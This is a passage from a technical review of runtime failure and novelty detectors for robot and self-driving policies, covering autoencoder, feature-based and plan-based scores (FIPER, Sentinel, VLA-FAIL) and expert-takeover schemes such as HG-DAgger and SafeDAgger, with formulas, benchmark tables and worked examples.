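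In familiar types of environment, the robot navigated 50% faster than a baseline that was always cautious. The time saved on a whole route depends on how much of it the autoencoder classifies as familiar. If the robot is 50% faster on 80% of the distance and no faster on the rest, the trip takes 0.8/1.5 + 0.2, or about 73% of the baseline time. If false alarms reduce the familiar share to 50%, the trip takes about 83% of the baseline time. A false alarm only slows the robot, so this design tolerates a noisy score better than one that stops the robot and calls a person.

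The thesis also describes an earlier predictor that did not use camera images and allowed collision-free navigation at up to twice the speed of conventional planners. Its Bayesian method relied on training data in familiar situations and automatically fell back on the prior where data were lacking. A neural network that takes raw images as input does not do this automatically, so Richter and Roy added the autoencoder. They chose it over ensembles and similar methods because those may not efficiently give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very unlike the training data.

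The cautious behaviour also lets the robot collect new training data safely. It can start with no training, treat every place as novel and drive cautiously. A self-supervised technique labels the images, so people don't have to. After retraining on them, the robot treats similar places as familiar and can drive faster there.

Engineers have to retrain both networks on images from the same places. If they add images of a new building to the autoencoder's training set but not to the collision predictor's, the gate will accept predictions about a building the collision predictor was never trained on. The training images can also include hazards that nobody noticed. An autoencoder learns fairly easily to reconstruct an anomaly that appears in its training images, so a glass door that the robot passed every day while driving cautiously will no longer raise the score.

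Richter and Roy recognised that their hallways were highly structured. According to Chen and colleagues, the pair noted that a pixel-by-pixel error would not work well where the training images vary more, as they do on real roads.

### Tests on legged robots, drones and simulated cars

Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020), in *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, applied the idea to the ground under ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe ground tends to be overconfident about terrain unlike either, so the researchers instead trained on image patches of places where the robot had stepped on earlier walks. Each patch combined more than one kind of sensor data. The robot could then avoid stepping on ground that looked unusual, without handing over control.

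They compared three detectors: a standard autoencoder; Deep SVDD, which fits a boundary around the normal examples; and Real-NVP, which estimates how common an example is among the normal ones. Real-NVP with an encoding network performed best, closely followed by the autoencoder. Footholds are a favourable case for reconstruction error because a small patch of ground contains little irrelevant detail.

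A drone in a tunnel sees a much more varied scene. *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues, 2022) considers a drone that inspects aqueducts over several kilometres with no connection to its operators. If it crashes, the operators lose the drone and learn nothing about the cause. A suspicious image is therefore a good reason to turn back. The operators can then inspect the image and, if it shows nothing dangerous, tell the system to ignore that sight on the next flight.

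The team, from the IDSIA artificial intelligence institute in Lugano and the drone company Hovering Solutions, published three datasets for testing this kind of detector:

| Dataset | Source | Frames | Hazards and other anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | Simulated drone flights | 143,070 | Dust, wet ceilings, hanging roots |
| Factory | A real drone | 12,040 | Mist, tape stretched between walls |
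| Corridors | A remotely driven wheeled robot | 52,607 | Eight types, including puddles, cables, screws, people and a dirty or tilted camera |

The autoencoders were trained only on normal frames. One that processed the whole frame reached an average AUROC of 0.82 over the three datasets. A code of 16 numbers best separated normal scenes from anomalies. With a very short code, the network rebuilt even normal scenes badly, and with a long one it rebuilt the anomalies well too.

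These scores measure how well the detector recognises frames that people labelled as anomalous. The labels depend on the robot, since screws on the floor can puncture inflated tyres but do not matter to a drone. The team also excluded from the scored test any frame in which the anomaly was not clearly visible at full resolution. A thin wire may be invisible until the robot is close, so the AUROC cannot show whether the robot would have enough distance to stop after an alarm.

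SelfOracle, a monitor that Andrea Stocco and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses that question more directly because its tests counted driving failures. The researchers added unusual conditions such as rain, fog and snow to a car simulator from the online school Udacity, and used autoencoders and other detectors to predict when a self-driving network would crash or leave the road. SelfOracle predicted 77% of these failures, up to six seconds ahead. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 60 m in six seconds, four times the 15 m it needs to stop in the earlier braking example. But six seconds was the longest warning, and weather is easier to detect than a small object because it changes the whole image.

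### Small hazards disappear in the average

A hazard that fills only a few pixels has little effect on the mean squared error. Suppose a frame has 64 × 64 pixels, or 4,096, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. An obstacle covers 40 of them, and the autoencoder gets each of those wrong by 0.5. The obstacle adds 40 × 0.25 / 4,096, or about 0.0024, to the error. A passing cloud that makes the autoencoder get every pixel wrong by 0.05 adds 0.0025, so a gate based on this error can't separate the obstacle from the cloud.

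Shrinking the image makes the problem worse because it reduces the contrast of thin objects. Mantegazza and colleagues' whole-frame detector reduced each 512 × 512 frame to 64 × 64 by averaging blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. A vertical wire two pixels wide fills at most a quarter of a block, so at most a quarter of its contrast remains when the image reaches the autoencoder.

The team therefore tested detectors that shrink the frame less and examine random patches of it. Each patch is 64 × 64 pixels and covers a quarter, a sixteenth or a sixty-fourth of the frame, depending on how much the frame is shrunk. The detector combines the patch errors into one score for the frame. The table gives the AUROC for some of the hazards.

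| Hazard | Whole frame | Patches of 1/4 | Patches of 1/16 | Patches of 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Camera defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Wet ceiling | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Cable on the floor | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Water puddle | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Screws on the floor | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Stretched tape | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
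| Hanging cable | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Patches considerably improved the detection of puddles and floor cables. But the AUROC never exceeded 0.60 for hanging cables and screws, and for tape it stayed below 0.5 (chance) at every scale. This is a serious weakness for a drone, which may crash into a thin object it fails to detect.

Demonstrations can make a detector look better than its test results justify. *Hazard Detection for Robotic Applications as Visual Anomaly Detection* (Mantegazza, 2024) reports that the system detected every anomaly in two demonstrations, one with a wheeled robot and one with a factory drone. In one factory flight, the whole-frame detector raised an alarm for the mist and later for the tape. Yet over the whole factory test set, the same type of detector ranked frames with tape no better than chance.

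Averaging the patch errors dilutes a small hazard again, and using their 70th to 80th percentile worked slightly better. Patches also take more computing. In the tunnels, the detector with one-sixteenth-size patches needed at least ten per frame to outperform the whole-frame version.

### Some unfamiliar images are easy to rebuild

Mist caused the opposite problem. The whole-frame detector found it easily, but the detector with the smallest patches scored 0.10, meaning it usually gave misty frames a lower novelty score than normal ones. A small patch of mist is almost uniform grey, which an autoencoder can rebuild without having been trained on mist. The large-scale pattern of light in the mist was harder to reproduce. An engineer could run both detectors and raise an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold, but if each detector flags 1% of normal frames, together they could raise false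 alarms on up to 2%.

The problem also occurs without patches, as in a toy autoencoder that compresses two-pixel images to one number. In every training image, the two pixels are equal and lie between 0 and 1. The network learns to store their average and output it twice. It reconstructs (0.5, 0.6) as (0.55, 0.55), with a mean squared error of 0.0025. It reconstructs (100, 100) with zero error, although that image is far from anything in the training set.

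The code reveals what the error misses. Training images have codes between 0 and 1, while the new image has a code of 100. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) uses this by measuring how far a code z lies from the training codes:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the average training code, and Σ describes how much the codes vary in each direction and how they vary together. A given departure from μ counts for more in a direction where the training codes hardly vary. The calculation adds little computing time, whereas finding the nearest training codes requires searching the stored training set for every frame.

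Real-NVP, the method that did best on ANYmal's footholds, can model more complicated arrangements of codes. It learns a reversible function m that spreads the training codes into a standard bell-shaped distribution. The novelty score is then

s(z) = −log p(m(z)) − log |det(∂m/∂z)|

where p is the density of the bell-shaped distribution. The first term grows as the transformed code moves away from the centre. The second corrects for how much m stretches or squeezes the space around z.

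In *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) tested this on a wheeled robot patrolling corridors. The dataset had 132,838 frames and 16 types of anomaly, from smudges of sawdust to doors that should have been closed. Reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 0.67, and Real-NVP applied to the same autoencoder's codes reached 0.73, a modest gain. Scores based on codes also bring back the risk of feature collapse, because the encoder may discard a small hazard altogether, so the two scores complement each other. In the toy example, (0.5, 0.6) has an ordinary code of 0.55, and only the reconstruction error shows that something is wrong.

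### Harmless changes in light

A change in brightness alters every pixel, so it can raise the reconstruction error even when the road ahead is clear. Rausch and colleagues mention earlier work in which an autoencoder trained on daytime driving flagged night-time images as novel. Flagging them may be right if the policy has never driven at night, but a vehicle should not stop just because a passing cloud changes the light.

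The simplest defence against lighting changes is to correct the image first. In the study of hazard datasets, the IDSIA team rescaled every frame to the same average brightness and contrast. In the later corridor study, they varied brightness and contrast during training so that the autoencoder would learn to reconstruct images despite those changes. Neither method fully deals with a sharp shadow across part of the floor. Engineers also need to decide which changes are harmless, since a complete loss of light in a corridor is a hazard for a robot that relies on a camera.

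Chen and colleagues replaced the squared error with the structural similarity index, or SSIM. It compares small patches of the original image x and the rebuilt image y:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1.

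Two changes to an image can produce the same squared error but very different SSIM values. For a patch with an average brightness of 100 and a variance of 100, making every pixel brighter by 10 gives a mean squared error of 100. The variance and covariance don't change, so SSIM is about 22,000/22,100, or 0.995. Adding random noise with a variance of 100 also gives a mean squared error of about 100, but it raises the noisy patch's variance to 200, so SSIM falls to about 200/300, or 0.67. Chen and colleagues show the same effect on a photograph, where brightening and noise produced squared errors of 90.6 and 91.7 but SSIM values of 0.98 and 0.64.

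They also tried removing irrelevant detail from the images before passing them to the autoencoder. VisualBackProp marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the steering network's output, typically the road edges. The autoencoder then reconstructs this map instead of the photograph, so details such as the shape of the clouds no longer affect the result. They trained the autoencoder on street images from Mountain View, California, and tested it on 500 further street images and 500 images from an indoor track for model cars. The average SSIM was about 0.7 for the streets and almost zero for the track, and the detector classified every track image as novel. A plain autoencoder with squared error separated the two sets less clearly.

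However, a street and an indoor track look very different, so the test does not show whether the method would notice a fallen arch on a familiar street. The map also makes the detector depend on the steering network, much as scores computed from the policy's own features depend on the policy. If the steering network does not respond to the arch, the map may leave it out.

### Learning from a few labelled hazards

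Operators who use a detector for some time will collect examples of real hazards. In their corridor study, Mantegazza and colleagues used such examples through a technique called *outlier exposure*. While Real-NVP learns the distribution of normal codes, training adds a penalty for each pair of one normal and one anomalous frame:

max(0, 100 + s(normal) − s(anomaly))

The penalty is zero once the anomalous frame's score is at least 100 higher than the normal frame's. With all 18,201 anomalous training frames, AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.80. The thesis reports this relative change as a 9.6% improvement.

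Just 64 labelled anomalous frames still helped, giving an AUROC of 0.75, and using more than about 1,000 improved it little. An ordinary classifier trained to separate normal from anomalous frames reached only 0.73 with the full set. With fewer than 64 examples, it did worse than Real-NVP without any labels, probably because a few examples cannot represent everything that might go wrong.

The model improved mostly on the types of hazard included in its training. Training on some types did not make it worse at detecting the others, and helped slightly with those once training included more than six types. Labels for puddles and cables are therefore unlikely to make a robot much better at detecting smoke.

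Labelling also takes people's time, and a fleet soon records more images than anyone can inspect. In his thesis, Mantegazza developed two methods for choosing which frames a person should label and compared them with six existing methods in more than 6,500 experiments. His methods worked best when the person labelled several frames at a time.

### Similar images that call for different actions

Two images can be almost identical and still require different actions. Rausch and colleagues give the example of two images of pedestrians near a zebra crossing, where the car must stop in one and may continue in the other. An autoencoder that rebuilds people and crossings well will give both images a low error, even if the policy has trained on only one of the situations.

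Rausch and colleagues studied the problem in a simple setting, using handwritten digits. Richter and Roy had shown that an autoencoder trained on digits could recognise letters as novel. Rausch and colleagues made the test harder by training on only seven of the ten digits and treating the other three as novel along with the letters. They expected a plain autoencoder to accept many images of the missing digits as familiar, because these consist of the same strokes as the digits it was trained on.

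Their alternative compares the system's classifier outputs for the original and rebuilt images. A small change in the pixels then counts as a large error if it changes the classifier's output. They report that this missed fewer novel images than earlier autoencoder methods, but they left tests in real traffic for later. On a road, the comparison would help only if the classifier responds to the detail that matters, such as whether the pedestrians are about to cross.

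## Measuring novelty inside the policy's own features

A reconstruction error counts every pixel, including those that don't affect the robot's actions. A designer can instead calculate the novelty score from the policy's features, the numbers its later layers use to compute an action.

Römer and colleagues tested one type of novelty detector on the policy's features and on raw images, and it performed significantly better on the features. They give two reasons. First, the encoder has already removed visual detail that the policy ignores and that would otherwise cause false alarms. Second, the encoder has already done most of the learning, so the detector needs only a small set of successful runs, 50 per task in simulation and 10 on real robots. In one simulated task, the encoder reduces a camera image of 786,432 values to 64 features.

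The main danger is feature collapse, in which the encoder discards information needed to detect a hazard. A detector trained on the features can also learn shortcuts. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its scores sometimes depended more on simple aspects of the robot's state, such as whether the gripper was open, than on what the cameras showed.

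### Scores that read only the observation

In the formulas below, x is an observation and z = h(x) is its features. None of these scores needs examples of failure.

The simplest is the *cluster distance* described earlier, which uses the nearest of a set of cluster centres cⱼ, often 64 of them:

s(x) = minⱼ ‖z − cⱼ‖

This treats all directions in feature space alike, unlike the *Mahalanobis distance* introduced earlier for autoencoder codes. Suppose two features vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 from the mean adds 0.25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance if it is in the first feature and 25 if it is in the second.

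*Random network distillation*, also described earlier, measures how badly a trained network f copies a frozen random network g:

s(x) = ‖f(z) − g(z)‖

Here f has trained only on features from successful runs, so the copy is usually poor elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues proposed a *flow-based density* score as part of a system called FAIL-Detect. A flow is a network that learns to move points from one distribution to another. Theirs moves the features of successful demonstrations towards random noise with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. If v(z) is the movement it predicts for a new observation, the score is the squared distance from the centre afterwards:

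s(x) = ‖z + v(z)‖²

Familiar features should end up near the centre, and unfamiliar ones tend to be further away. The formula avoids an integral that is hard to estimate with hundreds of features, but the result is not strictly a density. The training noise is unrelated to the features, so the best one-step prediction for any familiar z is the average of the noise, which is zero. In practice the score works more like a prediction error, as in random network distillation.

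Distance-aware methods derive the uncertainty from the policy network itself. SNGP, the method behind the 2020 and 2022 distance-awareness papers mentioned earlier, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and constrains the earlier layers to prevent feature collapse. In the simplest case its score is

s(x) = φ(z)ᵀ (I + Σᵢ φ(zᵢ)φ(zᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹ φ(z)

where φ passes the features through a set of random cosine waves and the sum covers the training examples zᵢ. Each similar training example lowers the score, so it stays high where there are none.

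SNGP changes the network, so an engineer has to train the policy with it. SCOD, which Apoorva Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2021, works on a network that has already been trained:

s(x) = tr(J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ)

Here J(x) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the network's weights, and Σ is large for weight changes that hardly affect the outputs on the training data. A high score means such changes would alter the output for x, so the training data did not determine what the network should do for x. The robot comparisons below include neither SNGP nor SCOD, so it is unclear how the two methods would rank.

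### Scores that read the planned actions

Many recent robot policies are generative, meaning they draw each plan at random from a learned distribution. A *diffusion policy*, for example, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plan remains. The plan, called an action chunk, might cover the next 16 actions, and the robot might carry out eight of them before planning again. Such plans contain information about the policy's state that the observation alone does not.

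Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, used the policy's own training loss as a score. They take the plan a that the policy has just produced, add fresh noise ε to it and measure how well the policy can recover that noise:

s(x, a) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(x, √αₜ·a + √(1 − αₜ)·ε, t)‖²

Here t is the noise level, αₜ sets how much of the plan remains at that level, and ε̂ is the policy's estimate of the noise. The average covers several noise samples and levels. The policy should estimate the noise accurately for plans that resemble the demonstrations for similar observations, and poorly for other plans.

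The diffusion loss has an advantage over ensembles when a task has several good solutions. For example, a robot may be able to go around a circle in either direction. At the starting point, some policies in an ensemble choose left and others right, so their disagreement is high even though the place is familiar. The diffusion loss stays low there and rises only away from the demonstrated paths. Lee and colleagues tested this score in simulated manipulation tasks, using policies trained to succeed about half the time and running each for 100 episodes. Compared with an ensemble of five policies, the diffusion loss improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 42.7% on average.

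*Action entropy*, which Römer and colleagues propose, handles multiple solutions differently. The policy draws a batch of plans for the same observation. For each future step, the method divides space into small cells and computes

E = −Σ p·log₂ p

where p is the share of plans that fall in each cell. The score is the sum of E over the steps. If half the plans pass a bollard 1 m to the left and half 1 m to the right, they occupy two cells and E is 1 bit. If they are spread evenly over eight points between those two positions, E is 3 bits. Their variance, by contrast, falls from 1 to 0.43 m², so a score based on variance would rate the scattered plans as more certain.

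*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), by Christopher Agia and colleagues, presents a third approach, a monitor called Sentinel. The robot replans before finishing its current plan, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time and computes a statistical distance between the overlapping parts. Large distances suggest that the policy's plans are inconsistent over time. A separate vision-language model checks for a robot that behaves consistently but makes no progress.

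| Score | What it reads | Extra work at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster or Mahalanobis distance | Observation | A distance calculation |
| Random network distillation on features | Observation | Two small networks |
| Flow-based density | Observation | One additional network |
| SNGP | Observation | A variance calculation in the last layer |
| SCOD | Observation | Derivatives of the policy network |
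| Diffusion loss | Observation and plan | A batch of passes through the policy |
| Action entropy | Plans | Many sampled plans |
| Sentinel's consistency check | Successive plans | Many sampled plans |

Random network distillation can also take the plan as a second input, as it does in FAIL-Detect.

Sampling many plans can make a check too slow to use on a real robot. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for Sentinel's consistency check with 256 plans, against about 0.04 seconds for the flow-based score. They therefore left Sentinel's check out of their tests on real robots. In one simulated task, successful runs took 151 steps on average, while the check raised its alarms after an average of 352. Varying the threshold over the run reduced this to 119.

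The consistency check also works poorly when a task has multiple solutions. In Römer and colleagues' block-sorting task, it caught only 9% of failures. Plans from just before and just after the robot chooses a block may differ greatly even in a good run, which makes the threshold too high to be useful. Both teams tested the consistency check without Sentinel's vision-language model, so their results do not measure the complete system.

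### Unfamiliar inputs that the policy can handle

The main objection to all novelty scores, raised earlier, is that the policy can handle many unfamiliar inputs. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, the clustering method caught 99% of failed runs but also flagged 76% of successful ones (a true negative rate of 0.24), even though its scores were clearly higher on average for failed runs. A difference between averages is therefore weak evidence that a score will make a good gate.

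A novelty score can also make the opposite error and miss failures that happen under familiar conditions. Xu and colleagues tried the same clustering method on a simulated robot that puts a square nut on a peg. Successful and failed runs had similar scores, and the detector classified most runs as successes. The robot's failures included letting the nut slip and placing it at an angle, both of which can happen in an ordinary scene.

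More sophisticated scores have the same weakness. In tests on a real two-armed robot, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel the robot had to fold and put a blue spatula beside it. In another task, they gave the robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one to wipe up a spill. With these changes, most methods raised many more false alarms at thresholds set under familiar conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run.

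Xu and colleagues note that the robot was often slow or jerky in these runs, and suggest that some of them should perhaps count as failures. Counting them that way might suit a factory that cares about quality, but a remote assistant who answers the alarm will find a robot that was about to finish its job. Separate thresholds for each condition reduced the problem, but setting them requires successful runs in the new condition, and a robot has none when it first meets that condition.

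### FIPER raises an alarm only when two signals agree

Römer and colleagues answer the objection by combining two signals. Their method, FIPER, uses random network distillation to check whether the features are unfamiliar and action entropy to check whether the policy is unsure what to do. An orange wall might raise the first score, but if the plans still agree, the robot carries on.

At each planning step, FIPER computes both scores and sums each over a window of recent steps. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their respective thresholds. The thresholds come from successful runs through conformal calibration, a statistical method for limiting false alarms, or from a simpler rule that sets a separate threshold for each time step.

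Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, three in simulation and two on real robots. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

| Task | Test runs | Flow-based score | Action entropy alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks into boxes (simulated) | 400 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 300 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
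| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

FIPER's average of 0.78 is the best of all the methods tested, but the case for combining signals is weaker than this figure suggests. In the three simulated tasks, which supplied 1,500 of the 1,540 test runs, adding the novelty score to action entropy improved accuracy by at most 0.01. Nearly all the gain came from the chair task, which had only 20 runs. Its true negative rate rose from about 0.6 with either signal alone to 0.93 with both. The researchers also chose each method's window length and threshold type by its performance on these five tasks, so all the methods may do worse on a new one.

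The rule for combining the signals matters more. An engineer can require both scores to exceed their thresholds (AND) or accept either one (OR).

| Rule | Threshold over the run | True positive rate | True negative rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Varies | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| AND | Constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| OR | Varies | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| OR | Constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

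In the earlier example of 100 delivery runs, 20 of which fail, the AND rule with varying thresholds would catch about 18 failures and interrupt 28 good runs. The OR rule with the same thresholds would catch all 20 failures but interrupt 76 good runs, which is little better than stopping every run at the start. OR becomes usable with constant thresholds, and Römer and colleagues suggest OR for robots whose failures could injure people or damage expensive equipment. It also suits a gate whose fallback only slows the robot down.

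Waiting for the second signal delays the alarm. Average detection time was 0.18 for random network distillation alone and 0.25 for action entropy alone, against 0.30 for FIPER. The delay was longest in the pretzel task, where a run may last 70 planning steps. Action entropy alone raised the alarm after about nine steps and FIPER after about 23, yet FIPER's accuracy was only 0.03 higher. The delay hardly matters for a rope on a table, but in the same time a moving vehicle could leave its recoverable region before the fallback starts.

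FIPER also has to sample between 30 and 256 plans at each step, which may be too slow for a small onboard computer. Römer and colleagues warn that widely varying demonstrations can raise the entropy even in successful runs. This raises the threshold, so the detector may miss failures.

### How long to accumulate the score

A gate that reacts to each score separately produces many false alarms, as the earlier comparison of single steps with short windows showed. Sentinel instead adds up the scores from the start of the run, but failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so their totals grow larger simply because more time has passed. A detector that responds only to this difference in length is little more useful than a timer. Römer and colleagues found that accumulating scores this way could improve accuracy but gave much later alarms.

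A sliding window forgets old scores:

S(t) = s(t) + s(t − 1) + … + s(t − w + 1)

where w is the number of planning steps in the window. FIPER performed best with windows of 25 and 50 steps for its two scores. These are long compared with some of the tasks. A chair-pushing run lasts at most 22 planning steps, so both windows cover the whole run and nothing is forgotten. An engineer who copies these settings to a robot that operates all day would get a different kind of detector.

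The best window length also depends on the consequences of an error. Römer and colleagues recommend a longer window for a warehouse robot, where a misplaced object is rarely dangerous and a person has to check each alarm. For a surgical assistant, earlier warnings may justify more false ones. Lee and colleagues use a simpler rule that calls the expert only if the score exceeds its threshold for K steps in a row. A brief spike can't trigger this rule, however high it is, whereas a single very high score can push a window's total over the threshold.

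### Adding a detector to a large model

Sampling dozens of plans takes especially heavy computation with a vision-language-action model. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents two scores that rely almost entirely on what the model already computes.

The first is a Mahalanobis distance on the features just before the last layer. The model has a separate set of features zₖ for each future action k, so the method computes a distance for each and takes the largest:

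s(x) = maxₖ (zₖ − μₖ)ᵀ (Σₖ + λI)⁻¹ (zₖ − μₖ)

Here μₖ and Σₖ are the mean and covariance of those features in the training data, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The features also depend on the random noise from which the model builds its plan, so the method uses the same noise every time to ensure that only the observation can change the score. Seligmann and colleagues applied random network distillation and the flow-based score to the same features. Both require extra training, but neither did better on average.

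Like Sentinel, the second score compares the overlapping parts of two successive plans, but it uses a single plan each time. It divides the difference by the range of movement in the new plan, so a disagreement of 3 cm counts ten times as much when the robot moves a plug 6 cm into a socket as it does during a 60 cm sweep. The score is then smoothed by adding 90% of the previous smoothed value to 10% of the new score. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1, the smoothed score takes seven updates to pass 0.5, which is about three seconds for a robot that replans twice a second.

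VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The tests covered six real-world tasks and two models, with about 80 runs per model on each task. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure closely related to average precision, for the larger model, π0.5 (3.6 billion parameters).

| Task | Plan consistency | Feature distance | VLA-FAIL (either) |
|---|---|---|---|
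| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of feature distance and plan consistency is reliable across tasks. The table supports this less clearly than they suggest, since plan consistency alone has a higher average (0.83) than the combination (0.77). In the kitchen task, plan consistency was almost perfect alone, and adding the feature distance made it worse by introducing false alarms. The combination does better when early warning counts. In the drawer task, it scored 0.47 on a measure that penalises late alarms, compared with 0.53 for plan consistency (lower is better).

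Plan consistency works well when an unfamiliar situation makes the robot move jerkily. Feature distance is better when the robot smoothly repeats a failed attempt or falls back on a habitual movement that does not fit the scene. An OR rule makes sense here because an AND rule would suppress correct alarms raised by only one score.

On a powerful desktop graphics card, the detector added 1 millisecond to the 77 milliseconds π0.5 takes and 3 milliseconds to the 136 the smaller model takes. The main preparation is a single pass over the model's fine-tuning data, which took about an hour for one task. A company using someone else's model may not have that data.

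VLA-FAIL can miss failures when both the features and the plans look normal. If the robot ignores the instruction and so confidently picks up the wrong cup, the cup is still familiar and the successive plans still agree. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model, as Sentinel does, to catch such errors, though it would respond more slowly.

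## Predicting when a learner will depart from its teacher

A novelty score does not show whether the policy is about to act wrongly. If an expert can demonstrate the right action, engineers can train a network to predict when the policy's action will differ from the expert's. This kind of failure score comes from *interactive imitation learning*, in which a learner drives, an expert corrects it, and the corrections become new training data.

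Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy on recordings of an expert. A skilled operator keeps a delivery robot in the middle of the pavement, so the recordings rarely show how to get back from the kerb. The trained policy makes small steering errors, drifts towards the kerb and reaches positions it has no data for, where its errors grow. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, lets the policy do some of the driving and has the expert label every state the robot reaches with the right action. It then retrains the policy on the old and new data, and repeats the process.

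DAgger requires a human expert to label every frame, and people drive badly when the car does not respond to their steering, as Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Some versions of DAgger switch control between the learner and the expert at random, which drivers may experience as a lag in the controls.

### Letting the human decide when to take over

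*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets a human expert decide when to switch control. The learner drives until the expert judges that it has entered a dangerous state. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control when ready. The algorithm keeps only the actions from these recoveries as new training data.

The takeovers also provide a way to set a threshold for an automatic gate. The learner was an ensemble of networks, and Kelly and colleagues recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the expert took over. They set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values, because the learner was closer to its final version by then.

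The researchers tested the threshold in a simulator, where a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Runs that started in states above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions and 20 times as many road departures per metre as runs that started below it. In a further test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. The researchers caution that this second test was too small to be conclusive.

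A human-operated gate requires someone to watch all the time. Kelly and colleagues also say it does not suit tasks in which the expert cannot recognise danger and react quickly. A robot-operated gate uses a score to determine when to call the expert, who can do other work in the meantime.

### SafeDAgger predicts disagreement

Zhang and Cho built a gate of this kind, called SafeDAgger, for a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The policy used camera images to choose a steering angle between −1 and 1 and to decide whether to brake. The expert was a program that could read the exact positions of the road and the other cars.

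The researchers first needed labels for the gate's classifier. They compared the policy's steering angle u with the expert's angle u* and labelled a frame unsafe if

(u − u*)² > 0.0025

A frame counts as unsafe when the learner's steering differs from the teacher's by more than 0.05, or 2.5% of the full steering range. This threshold was chosen so that roughly 20% of the initial training frames would count as unsafe.

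The classifier is a small network that reads the policy's own features, so it gives a single-model score. It learns to predict the label from the image alone and therefore does not need the expert's action once it is trained. The training loop works as follows:

1. The expert drives and collects one set of frames for the policy and another for the classifier.
2. The policy learns to copy the expert, and the classifier learns where the policy's steering is outside the tolerance.
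3. The policy drives. Whenever the classifier predicts an unsafe frame, the expert drives instead.
4. The algorithm keeps only the frames that the classifier flagged, together with the expert's actions. It retrains both networks and returns to step 3.

Zhang and Cho used seven tracks for training and three for testing, with up to three laps on each test track. Before any corrections, the cloned policy could not drive well alone, but it drove perfectly with the gate. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of corrections, the policy drove perfectly without the expert. Zhang and Cho plot the average number of laps and the damage per lap but give no crash counts, and at most nine laps per condition are too few to estimate how often rare failures occur.

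SafeDAgger's three rounds added 70,000 labelled frames. Ordinary DAgger collected up to 390,000 frames in each round, and an expert would have to label all of them. For a fair comparison, the researchers trained ordinary DAgger on a random sample the same size as SafeDAgger's. SafeDAgger still improved faster, so its classifier was selecting more useful frames.

The handover was easy in this test because the expert program could take over within one frame, a thirtieth of a second. In an additional run, the classifier predicted disagreement one second ahead, with similar results. A car at 20 m/s covers 20 m in that second but needs 50 m to stop under the braking assumptions used earlier.

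### LazyDAgger reduces the number of switches

A person needs time to stop other work and understand the robot's situation. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, express the human's workload as

B = L·C + D

where C is the number of switches in either direction, D is the number of actions the human performs, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

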